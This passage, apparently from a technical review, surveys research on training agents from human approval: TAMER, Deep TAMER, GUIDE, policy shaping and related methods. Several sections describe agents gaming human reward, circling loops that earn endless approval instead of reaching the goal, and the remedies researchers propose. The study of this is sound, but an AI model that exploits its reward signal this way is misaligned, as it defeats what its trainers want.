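An action that began 0.5 seconds before the press and ended 0.25 seconds before it gets F(0.5) − F(0.25) = 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31 of the credit. The middle column below gives the shares for an agent that acts every quarter of a second.

| Time before the press | Share of credit | Share if the curve starts at 0.2 seconds |
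| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 seconds | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 seconds | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 seconds | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 to 1 second | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Earlier | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The last column is there because the plain curve breaks one of Knox and Stone's own rules. They give no credit to anything in the last 0.2 seconds before a press, since nobody can respond that fast, but the plain curve puts about 16% of the credit there. Delaying the whole curve by 0.2 seconds is one way to fix this. (Knox and colleagues put the minimum at 0.3 seconds.)

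The way credit is divided between actions can change a good deal with the choice of curve. Suppose a car accelerates left for three-quarters of a second, then right for a quarter of a second, and the trainer presses "p" at the end of that second. The plain curve gives accelerating left almost three times as much credit as accelerating right, while the delayed curve gives it more than fifty times as much.

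To update the model, the program multiplies each recent action's features by that action's share of the credit and adds the results. It treats the sum as a single action, predicts the human reward for it, compares the prediction with h and adjusts the weights as before. One press can therefore credit an action the trainer didn't mean to reward, but over many presses the actions the trainer likes should get more of the credit than the actions around them.

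People also respond to what they expect to happen. An owner who sees her dog staring at a cupcake shouts "No!" before the dog has done anything wrong. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in a simulated kitchen, where trainers could click on an object to give the agent a reward related to it. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray that it had never handled, 15 of 18 people gave a positive reward for that object, apparently to encourage the agent to pick it up. TAMER assigns all credit to the past, so it would attach that reward to whatever the agent had just been doing. To avoid this problem, Knox and Stone told trainers not to respond to actions they only anticipated.

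### Fast learning and a low ceiling

The nine Tetris trainers did two practice runs before the run that counted, which lasted ten games. By the third game, their agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines, which was close to their best. Knox and Stone compared this average with published results for agents that had learned from environmental reward.

| Method | Lines cleared at game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach peak |
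| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER clearly learned faster, though the table slightly overstates its advantage. One version of the relational learner cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its designers rejected it because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it had learned. The entry for policy iteration is also puzzling, because Knox and Stone write elsewhere in the paper that this method started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game. Counting games also leaves out the trainer's practice and her prior knowledge of Tetris. TAMER is designed to use that knowledge, but this means the table compares an agent that had a teacher with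 agents that had none.

The best autonomous method eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER. The features can't fully explain the gap, because some of the better methods used the same ones. Knox and Stone suspected that small updates with a constant step size limited TAMER, since other algorithms that learn this way have also done badly at Tetris. They also suggested that a weighted sum of the features might be good enough to choose placements but not to predict how much a person will approve of each one.

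The trainers might also have been partly responsible for the limit. To get an agent from 66 lines to thousands, a person would presumably have to notice small differences between placements that all look reasonable. The experiment can't show whether trainers could do this, because feedback dropped sharply after the third game and most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth, so most of the agents were no longer learning after that. The average still varied because Tetris pieces come in random order. In game nine, one agent cleared 809 lines, which added about 90 to the average of the nine agents.

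Knox and Stone plotted results separately for the five trainers who knew artificial intelligence and the other four, but only to show that people without technical training could use the method. They did not try to compare such small groups.

In Mountain Car, the agent chose to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast about every 150 milliseconds, so the program had to spread the credit for each press over several recent actions. Knox and Stone used a flat curve instead of the gamma curve, treating every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press came just as an action ended, that action got no credit, the one before it got 0.25, and the two before that got 0.375 each.

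Four of the nineteen people who trained cars had no computer science background. Knox and Stone say a quarter could not program, which is slightly more than four people, so some of the other fifteen may not have been able to either. The trainers were told to use single presses, as soon as possible after the behaviour in question, and that getting the car to the goal was not good enough if it could get there faster. Everyone trained three cars for twenty episodes each, with the first car for practice. An episode was one trip to the goal.

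For comparison, Knox and Stone tuned one Sarsa agent to do as well as possible over its first three episodes and another over twenty. On average, the TAMER cars beat the three-episode agent throughout and the twenty-episode agent for five episodes, until it caught up. The results depended heavily on the trainer. Cars trained by the best five people beat both Sarsa agents, while those trained by the worst five did somewhat worse than the twenty-episode agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the others or marginally better.

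The advantage over Sarsa was smaller than in Tetris, but the comparison was also less favorable to TAMER. Knox and Stone tuned each Sarsa agent over at least fifty rounds, changing one setting and testing the result each time, and the episode counts exclude these rounds. For a robot that can fail only a few times on the road, failures during tuning matter too.

Both experiments suggest using human reward early, when the agent knows nothing, and environmental reward, if available, later to improve beyond what the trainer can teach. Knox pursued this idea in his dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, which reports two ways of combining the signals that consistently outperformed learning from either alone.

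### From hand-picked features to pixels

TAMER relied on a person to choose features such as holes and column heights. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts human reward from the screen image. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can curve it once on its way to the pins.

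The agent's state consisted of the last two screens, or 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from the key presses of one short session. Before involving a trainer, Warnell and colleagues therefore trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from them. They then kept that part fixed, so during the session the agent only had to learn how the trainer's reward depended on those 100 numbers and the four available actions.

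The program also stored each of the trainer's responses with the actions it might refer to, and repeatedly reused these records for further updates. The agent acted about twenty times a second. The trainer responded about once every 25 steps, and the program made an extra update from stored responses every 10 steps.

Warnell and colleagues treated every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely, so each response could refer to any of about 76 actions. Their treatment of credit also differs from Knox and Stone's. The program tries to make the prediction for each of those actions match the whole of h, and uses the action's share of the credit to set how much a mismatch counts:

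loss = credit × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

With a window this wide, a single response gives little information about any one action, so the agent had to rely on many responses, typically about 1,000 in a fifteen-minute session.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for fifteen. The agents' average score passed their trainers' after seven minutes and a professional game tester's by the end. Every agent at least matched its own trainer, and six of the nine did better. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same screen images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms also learned nothing useful in fifteen minutes. Algorithms of this kind had failed to learn the game even after 50 to 100 million steps, compared with about 18,000 in a fifteen-minute session.

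So a person can train an agent to play better than she does, at least in this game. A program that only copies demonstrations would normally do no better than its teacher. But two games are a poor measure of how well someone can bowl. Bowling also suits the method unusually well, because the player makes only a few important choices with each ball and the trainer sees within seconds whether they worked. The game gives points so rarely that an agent learning from the score alone gets little feedback. Comparing the agent with the original TAMER doesn't show how much the network, the compression and the reuse of responses each contributed, because all three changed together.

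### When standards drift and the trainer leaves

TAMER and Deep TAMER both use predicted human reward in place of the task's reward, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes them as "reward replacement". Some newer systems use both human feedback and the task's reward. In GUIDE (2024), the trainer continuously rates the agent from −1 to 1, and the program combines her ratings with an occasional reward from the environment. It also trains a model to predict her ratings and uses the predictions after she leaves, so the agent can keep learning without her, whereas Deep TAMER's agents could keep improving only while the trainer was there.

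Inconsistent ratings become more of a problem once the trainer has gone, because the model no longer gets corrections. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for inconsistency in GUIDE's recordings of 50 people training agents to bowl, find a treasure, and play hide and seek, for five or ten minutes per task. Especially in the two longer tasks, the same person often gave very different ratings to clips that looked almost identical from different parts of the session.

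Ji and Chen think the trainers' standards had shifted. Early on, people reward an agent for exploring at all, and later they expect it to head for the goal. Knox and Stone had suspected the same shift in 2008, and Ji and Chen's evidence is more direct. But it consists mainly of plots and pairs of similar clips, which would look much the same if people had rated carelessly.

Their remedy is to compare ratings only with others given at about the same time. Suppose that early in training a person gives 0.5 for exploring and 0.1 for standing still, and later gives −0.2 for exploring and 0.6 for approaching the treasure. A model fitted to all the ratings would predict about 0.15 for exploring, hardly better than standing still. Comparing only ratings given close together yields two consistent results: exploring is better than standing still, and approaching the treasure is better than exploring.

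Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairwise preferences. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it counts them as a tie. It then trains a reward model to score the preferred clip in each pair higher. The trainer gives ordinary ratings and never compares two clips herself.

After the trainers left, the agents continued for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the other tasks. Ji and Chen first tested the method on the 15 trainers with the best scores on cognitive tests, whose feedback had worked best in GUIDE. With these trainers, agents that learned from preferences did better in all three tasks than agents that learned from the original ratings. With all 50 trainers, the preference method did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding the treasure, perhaps because comparing neighbouring ratings can't help much when a trainer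 isn't paying attention.

A second version pools the trainers' reward models. Each of the 50 models votes on which of two clips is better, and the program trains a new model on the share of votes each clip receives. This worked best in every condition, and in the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks it even beat an agent trained on a detailed reward function that experts had written. With pooling, though, one person can no longer train an agent to suit her own preferences, as she can with TAMER, because the vote removes the preferences on which she differs from everyone else.

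### Taking over the controls

Many recent robot systems let the person do more than approve or disapprove. When the robot gets into trouble, she takes the controls and corrects it. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call such interventions a prominent strategy for training physical robots. HIL-SERL, one of the systems that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience.

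An intervention shows the robot what to do, rather than only telling it that something was wrong. But the person needs controls that fit the robot and enough skill to use them, which are requirements TAMER was meant to avoid. Her corrections also aren't always improvements. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who already knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks. Judged by reference action values, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* concludes that a program should treat corrections as soft guidance rather than commands.

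Approval may still help sort good corrections from bad ones. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports promising results from combining evaluative feedback with corrections, since a teacher can use the feedback to discard examples that would otherwise spoil the training data. Reaction time also remains a difficulty, because people take over some moments after the mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) is about this problem.

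Interventions also require someone to watch the robot constantly. Liu and colleagues argue that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long such training can last. Their system does not use a supervisor. *UniIntervene++* keeps a person on hand for safety but trains a second agent to decide when to step in, what to do, and when to hand back control.

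## Why human approval cannot simply be added up as reward

A TAMER agent ignores all the approval it might earn after its next action. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to collect as much reward as possible over a long period, with a discount factor that programmers rarely set below 0.9. Programmers could easily give such a learner the trainer's numbers in place of environmental reward, and they would have a good reason to do so. The trainer has to teach every step to an agent that considers only the next reward, whereas an agent that looks ahead could in principle learn from a reward given only at the goal, work out the steps for itself, and perhaps find a better route than the trainer knows.

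But the people who built agents of this kind had mostly avoided high discount factors. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, compared the discount factors of six earlier projects. Cobot used 0.7, two projects used 0.75 and two used 0.9. The last one used 0.99, but its agent acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its full value. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before. Knox and Stone propose an explanation based on how people give feedback when they aren't told how the agent learns.

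### Teaching a robot to bake

Most early systems treated human reward like any other reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal questioned whether people use it that way. They had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, pick up objects, put them down, and use one on another. It had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave Sophie a reward of −1 and ended the attempt.

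The trainer could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up for a green bar or down for a red one. The instructions said that if she clicked on an object first, Sophie would know the message was about that object. In fact, the clicks only recorded what the trainer had in mind, and Sophie's learning algorithm applied every reward to the whole situation. The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method similar to Sarsa, with a discount factor of 0.75. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, and all but one succeeded. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone after training.

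Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object rewards were about the object Sophie had last used. Some said in interviews that they had been pointing out which object to use next. In the clearest case, most participants gave a reward for an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. A Q-learner, like a TAMER agent, credits that reward to whatever it has just done. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* later reported that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally combine instruction with evaluation, and choose between them according to how expert the robot seems and how well it is learning.

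People also gave Sophie mostly positive rewards, which made up 69.8% of the total. Sophie's improvement doesn't fully explain this, because 16 of the 18 participants already gave more positive rewards than negative ones in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to encourage Sophie, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have punished Sophie less because punishment seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learner doesn't visibly react to a single reward of either kind. The study can't separate the two explanations. For the next version, Thomaz and colleagues planned to have Sophie undo its last action after a punishment, and to give trainers separate ways to guide and encourage it.

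Finally, participants changed how they taught as they came to understand Sophie. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to tail off, as it had with Cobot. Instead, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and by the third quarter many people were giving about one reward for every action. They explained in interviews that they had come to realise their feedback was helping, even when Sophie showed no immediate response. They had also tried the object rewards, concluded that these made no difference, and stopped using them, which was correct. (Unlike the Tetris and Mario trainers, Sophie's could end the session whenever they liked, so anyone who lost interest could leave instead of falling silent.)

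### Earning more by circling

Of these habits, Knox and Stone blame the surplus of approval for the trouble with high discount factors. They found the same surplus in their own records. Of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the Mountain Car, 45 gave more approval than disapproval in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game approved more than they disapproved.

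Suppose an agent is learning to walk to a goal five steps away, and the trainer approves of each step along the right path, for a reward of +1. The agent can also walk a four-step loop back to where it started. The trainer approves of the first three steps, which look reasonable on their own, and disapproves of the last, so a lap earns +1, +1, +1 and −1. The task is *episodic*, meaning it ends when the agent reaches the goal. The agent then begins a new attempt, but rewards from later attempts don't count toward the return from this one.

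One lap is worth 1 + γ + γ² − γ³. Each later lap is worth γ⁴ times the one before it, so the totals are:

circling for ever: (1 + γ + γ² − γ³) ÷ (1 − γ⁴)

walking to the goal: 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴

| Discount factor | Circling for ever | Walking to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 3.27 | 3.36 |
| 0.9 | 5.76 | 4.10 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 4.9 |

With a discount factor above about 0.81, the agent collects more total discounted reward by going around the loop forever than by reaching the goal. This happens even though the trainer approved of every step to the goal and disapproved of part of the loop, because her approval stops when the agent reaches the goal but continues as long as it stays in the loop. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

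To make reaching the goal worth more than circling, the trainer would have to raise the reward for the last step from 1 to about 49 if the discount factor were 0.99. With a discount factor of 1, no finite reward would be enough, because the total for circling grows without limit. She could instead punish the loop until a lap no longer earned anything, which would take a −3 for the bad step with a discount factor of 1. But she would have to do the same for every other loop the agent might find, including walking back and forth between two cells, and Knox and Stone doubt that people would naturally give feedback like that.

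*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports six experiments that test this explanation. In one, Knox and Stone used the records of 19 Mountain Car trainers to model each person's reward, then trained new agents on each model for 4,000 episodes at discount factors from 0 to 1. An episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal. With a discount factor of 1, the agents for all 19 trainers finished with the worst possible score, and with 0.99, the agents for 18 did. Yet for every trainer, the agent with a discount factor of 1 collected more predicted approval per episode than the one with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and each was looping through roughly the same positions. The agents had often driven well at first and then rapidly got worse.

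These trainers had taught agents that valued only the next reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. For the next experiment, Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to train an agent that already had the discount factor under test. The trainers had to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They watched the robot move about once every 0.8 seconds and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it.

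The robot ran an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which learns to predict human reward in the same way as TAMER but uses the predictions to plan. It knows where each move leads, and about 40 times per move it recalculates the value of every cell:

V(s) ← the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a

V(s) is the most reward the robot can expect to collect from cell s onwards, and s′ is the cell that action a leads to. The robot's plan stayed close to the best one for the approval it had received so far, so if the robot still didn't reach the water, the cause had to be the aim of maximising approval.

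After Knox and Stone removed incomplete or careless sessions, 42 trainers remained, with seven to ten for each discount factor. The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots reached the water five times within 300 moves. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 is significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 is not. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of approval to disapproval than any robot that did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if approval simply meant that a robot was doing well.

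Some trainers noticed that approval wasn't working. One whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most people punished more than they rewarded, whereas everyone whose robot had a discount factor of 0 rewarded more. So people partly adapt their bias towards approval to the agent they have, but these trainers did not adapt enough. Feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop with a positive total, including feedback from 10 of the 14 trainers in the groups with discount factors of 0.99 and 1.

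### Starting again instead of stopping

If the agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the supply of approval, one remedy is to make the task *continuing*. Reaching the goal then sends the agent back to the start, and the agent counts the approval it earns there as a consequence of reaching the goal. The trainer sees the same thing as before, but the agent's calculation changes. In the worked example, walking to the goal repeatedly earns +1 at every step, which is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, while circling is still worth 50.8.

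This works because extra approval no longer changes which behaviour is best. Suppose a generous trainer adds 1 to every reward. In a continuing task, this adds 1 ÷ (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, it adds more to policies that take longer to finish, and the most to policies that never finish.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with this change and 107 trainers. Robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and those with 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time an agent had learned from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future. Robots with a discount factor of 1 did somewhat worse, as expected, because without discounting, the reward totals in a task that never ends are infinite and the agent can't compare them.

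Knox and Stone also checked whether looking ahead had the expected benefits. For the robots that had learned the route well, they blocked it two cells before the goal, forcing them to find another way. Of those with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 out of 19 still reached the water. So did 1 of 14 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 of 12 with a discount factor of 1, but none with a discount factor below 0.9. In another test, the robots started from each of ten cells off the best route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 reached the water from all ten. These robots had apparently learned where the goal was, as well as which moves the trainer liked. However, robots with different discount factors may have wandered through different parts of the maze during training, which would have given some more practice in the test cells.

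### When the agent can't plan everywhere

A computer can recalculate every value in a 30-cell maze many times a second. Most tasks are far too large for that, so common algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER that did this by simulating possible routes from the robot's position. In the continuing maze, with a discount factor of 0.99, this version took an average of 272 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the original. With this version, agents no longer did clearly better in the continuing task than in the episodic one.

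They again attribute this to the surplus of approval. Every cell starts with a value of 0. Because most feedback is positive, the cells the robot visits soon have higher values than the unvisited ones, so it stays among them. The trainer then never gets to reward moves near the goal, and those rewards might have drawn the robot there. Giving unvisited cells high initial values would make the robot explore, but too much exploring would make it seem to ignore the trainer and would waste the few minutes of attention she is willing to give.

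The results in Mountain Car were more encouraging. Knox and Stone had agents learn from the 19 trainers' recorded rewards in a continuing version of the task, and the agents did better than in the episodic version at every discount factor of 0.3 or higher. At 0.99, the car reached the goal about 153 steps sooner on average. But performance still fell as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9. The best discount factor, 0.7, beat 0 by only eight steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

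The remaining experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water. Without a pit, the trainer can succeed in an episodic task by punishing everything, because the robot learns to end the episode as soon as possible and can only do so by reaching the water. With the pit, a robot trained this way would learn to enter the pit instead, because that ends the episode sooner.

The robot with the full planner again did best when the task was continuing. In the episodic version, it did significantly worse than the robot that planned only from nearby cells. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the loops that earned endless approval, and so was more likely to reach the water by chance. If so, better planning can make the result worse when the robot is pursuing the wrong goal.

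Knox and Stone recommend that an agent learning from human reward either value only the near future or treat its task as continuing. They prefer the first option in practice, because no one had yet found an algorithm that could look far ahead in a complex task without running into these problems. This gives TAMER's discount factor of 0 a better justification than the assumption that trainers have already thought about the future. However, the evidence comes from only one simulated car and one small maze with a single goal, and Knox and Stone warn that different keys, instructions or tasks might change the results.

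### Is approval a reward or a comment?

The positive circuits might mean that people teach badly, or that they expect a different kind of learner from the one in the computer. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two models of what teachers expect. In the *reward-maximising* model, the teacher expects the learner to try to get as much reward as possible over time. In the *action-feedback* model, the teacher expects the learner to take a reward to mean "that was right" and a punishment to mean "that was wrong", and to try to do what is right.

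When the discount factor is 0, both learners choose the same actions, so telling the models apart requires a task in which future rewards matter. Ho and colleagues used a virtual dog in a yard of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path around the edge of the yard to the house without stepping into the garden. A teacher who comments on each action will reward the dog for walking along the path towards the house, punish it for entering the garden, and reward it for coming out again. A dog that maximises total reward can exploit this by following the path for three steps, cutting back through the garden, with two punishments on the way, and starting again with a net gain. A teacher who expected that kind of dog would keep the rewards along the way small enough that the loop produced no net gain.

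In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move in the yard. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues converted the responses to numbers from −1 to +1 and added them up around the loop. The average total was +1.20, and the responses of 36 of the 39 people would have given a dog a net positive reward for walking in circles.

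They also ruled out the possibility that people think dogs care only about immediate rewards. Of those asked, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. If praise and scolding are equally strong, that is true only for a dog with a discount factor above about 0.79. So the teachers thought the dogs had enough foresight to exploit the loop, but still left it in place.

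The action-feedback model fitted much better than the reward-maximising model, which described just one participant, but it didn't fit everyone. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of responses, 17 rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the model predicts. Another 17 rewarded the dog whenever it was on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Most of these had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they hadn't misunderstood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the rule about the garden first. Neither kind of learner would learn to go home from this feedback. A dog that maximised reward could pace up and down the path for ever, and treating the task as continuing wouldn't stop it, since pacing would earn as much per step as going home. A dog that took the feedback as comments on its actions would learn that both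 directions were right.

In the second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed the same script for everyone, gradually improving and then walking the loop on the last day. The total reward for the loop was +0.67, smaller than before, and was positive for 24 of the 37 people. Rewards for correct moves also shrank once the dog knew the way, as though some teachers were gradually withdrawing them. A reward-maximising learner would treat a smaller reward as a sign that the action had become less valuable, when the teachers presumably meant that the dog no longer needed telling.

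This evidence shows that people's feedback suits a learner that interprets comments, but it is weaker evidence of what people expect. A teacher may leave in place a loop that yields net reward because she hasn't thought several steps ahead, and the dog walked the loop only once, so she had little chance to see it gain from doing so. Knox and Stone's trainers, who could watch their robots circle, did turn to punishment. To address this, Ho, Cushman and colleagues added experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) in which people taught live learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms maximised reward, while others treated it as a signal of what the teacher wanted. Across three sets of experiments, they concluded that people have a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate. This agrees with the maze results, where trainers adapted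 to a robot that maximised reward but most still left it a loop to exploit.

The two readings also lead to different behavior when the feedback stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a toddler whose mother smiles to encourage her to open a box, then leaves. If the child had been working for smiles, she would have no reason to continue. If she took the smile as a sign that she was on the right track, she would keep trying, as parents generally expect. Trainers who stop giving feedback once their agent behaves well seem to expect the agent to keep behaving well too.

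People also seem to interpret punishment this way when others use it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, which would be hard to explain if punishment were only something to avoid. Ho and Cushman took part in all of these studies, so researchers outside the group have yet to test the conclusion. The maze results don't depend on that conclusion, however, and they give an engineer the same practical reason not to add approval up.

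## Approval as a label or a comparison: policy shaping and COACH

A program that doesn't add up approval still needs a rule for turning a press into a change of behaviour. TAMER treats a press as an example of a number it should learn to predict. In *policy shaping*, a press labels the agent's action as right or wrong. In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), a press means the action was better or worse than what the agent usually does. Even if the trainer presses the same two keys in every case, the agents can end up behaving differently, especially once she stops.

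### Counting approvals as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, introduced an algorithm called Advise for agents that also receive environmental reward. For each action in each state, Advise subtracts the number of disapprovals from the number of approvals. Call the result d, and let C be the trainer's *consistency*, the probability that any one press is correct. The probability that the action is right is then:

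Cᵈ ÷ [Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ]

This follows from Bayes' rule. Before any feedback, the odds that the action is right are even. A trainer with a consistency C of 0.8 approves of a right action with probability 0.8 and of a wrong one with probability 0.2, so each approval multiplies the odds by four and each disapproval divides them by four. When d is 2, the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is about 0.94. If C is 0.5, she is equally likely to approve of a right or a wrong action, so the probability stays at 0.5 however much feedback she gives.

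Only the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals matters, so five approvals and three disapprovals count the same as two approvals and none. This assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent, like slips of the finger. But a trainer who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again, and then her repeated presses make the agent more confident than it should be.

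In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that the trainer had a single best action in mind for each state, so approving one action counts against the others. With three actions whose differences are 1, 0 and −1 and a consistency of 0.8, the odds are 4 : 1 : ¼, or probabilities of 76%, 19% and 5%.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the agent has learned from environmental reward. Suppose the agent's experience gives probabilities of 70% for left and 30% for right, while the feedback gives 20% for left and 80% for right. The products are 0.14 for left and 0.24 for right, so the agent goes right 63% of the time.

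A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that counting the labels essentially converts them to values, which Griffith and colleagues claimed to avoid. Although d is a number, it measures how sure the agent should be that an action is right, not how much reward to expect from it. Advise keeps a separate count for each state and action and never adds counts along a route, so an agent can't accumulate approval by walking in circles.

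Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They simulated the trainer to control how often it responded and how often it was right. They compared Advise with three methods that first turn feedback into a reward or value. Each method's score was its improvement over an agent learning alone, divided by the maximum possible reward. When the simulated trainer responded to every action without mistakes, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and the best alternative scored 0.58. In Frogger the scores were 0.45 and 0.16. When the trainer responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still led in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09), but one alternative beat it in Pac-Man (0.25 to 0.13).

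Advise's clearest practical advantage is that it has only one setting, an estimate of how consistent the feedback is. The alternatives had several, which Griffith and colleagues tuned by hand. When they enlarged Frogger and kept the old settings, feedback barely helped the other three methods but still helped Advise. They also tested Advise with wrong estimates when the true consistency was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, it wasted most of the feedback. With an estimate of 1, it learned faster in these two games, but they warn that overestimating can lead to a worse policy, particularly when feedback is rare.

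These tests favour Advise in one respect, because the simulated trainer made the kind of random mistakes the formula assumes. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers. They watched recorded games of Pac-Man, in which the character paused after each move, and pressed "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. New agents then learned from the game's rewards and each person's labels, with the consistency set at 0.7.

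| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated trainer because it was based on only one way of winning and gave disapproval for moves that belonged to any other. Their advantage is partly due to this flaw in the simulation, but the result shows that human labels were good enough for the method to work. Cederborg and colleagues calculated their narrow margins of error by treating the 30 runs with each person's labels as separate samples, so the margins understate how much the results might change with a different group of 26 people.

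Advise needs the agent to visit the same state more than once, which rarely happens when the state is a camera image. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) therefore trains a neural network to use labels on similar situations to predict whether an action is right. On average, this approach matched or beat the comparison methods in simulation.

### What a trainer means by silence

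Cederborg's volunteers gave no response to about 30% of the actions. Advise normally ignores silence, but the researchers also tried counting it as approval and as disapproval. Counting it as approval improved the agents' scores, even when the researchers had told volunteers that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better. However, labelling every recorded action "good" also worked better than labelling every one "bad", because the recorded player was better than random. The improvement may therefore reflect the quality of the recorded play more than what people meant by silence.

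Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, let the meaning of silence depend on the trainer. They call a trainer *reward-focused* if she usually praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, *punishment-focused* if she does the opposite, and *balanced* if she usually responds to both. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes her with three numbers: the probability ε that she misjudges an action, the probability μ₊ that she stays silent when she thinks it was right, and the probability μ₋ that she stays silent when she thinks it was wrong. The chances of silence are then:

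after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

In one of their simulations, Loftin and colleagues modeled a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. This trainer is silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about six. Swapping the two μ values gives a punishment-focused trainer, whose silence is equally strong evidence that the action was right. Silence from a balanced trainer, who is silent equally often after right and wrong actions, is not evidence either way.

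SABL must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, while a second version, I-SABL, infers it. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in one situation, I-SABL can check how often the trainer responded to right and wrong actions there. It can then use her habits to interpret her silence in other situations.

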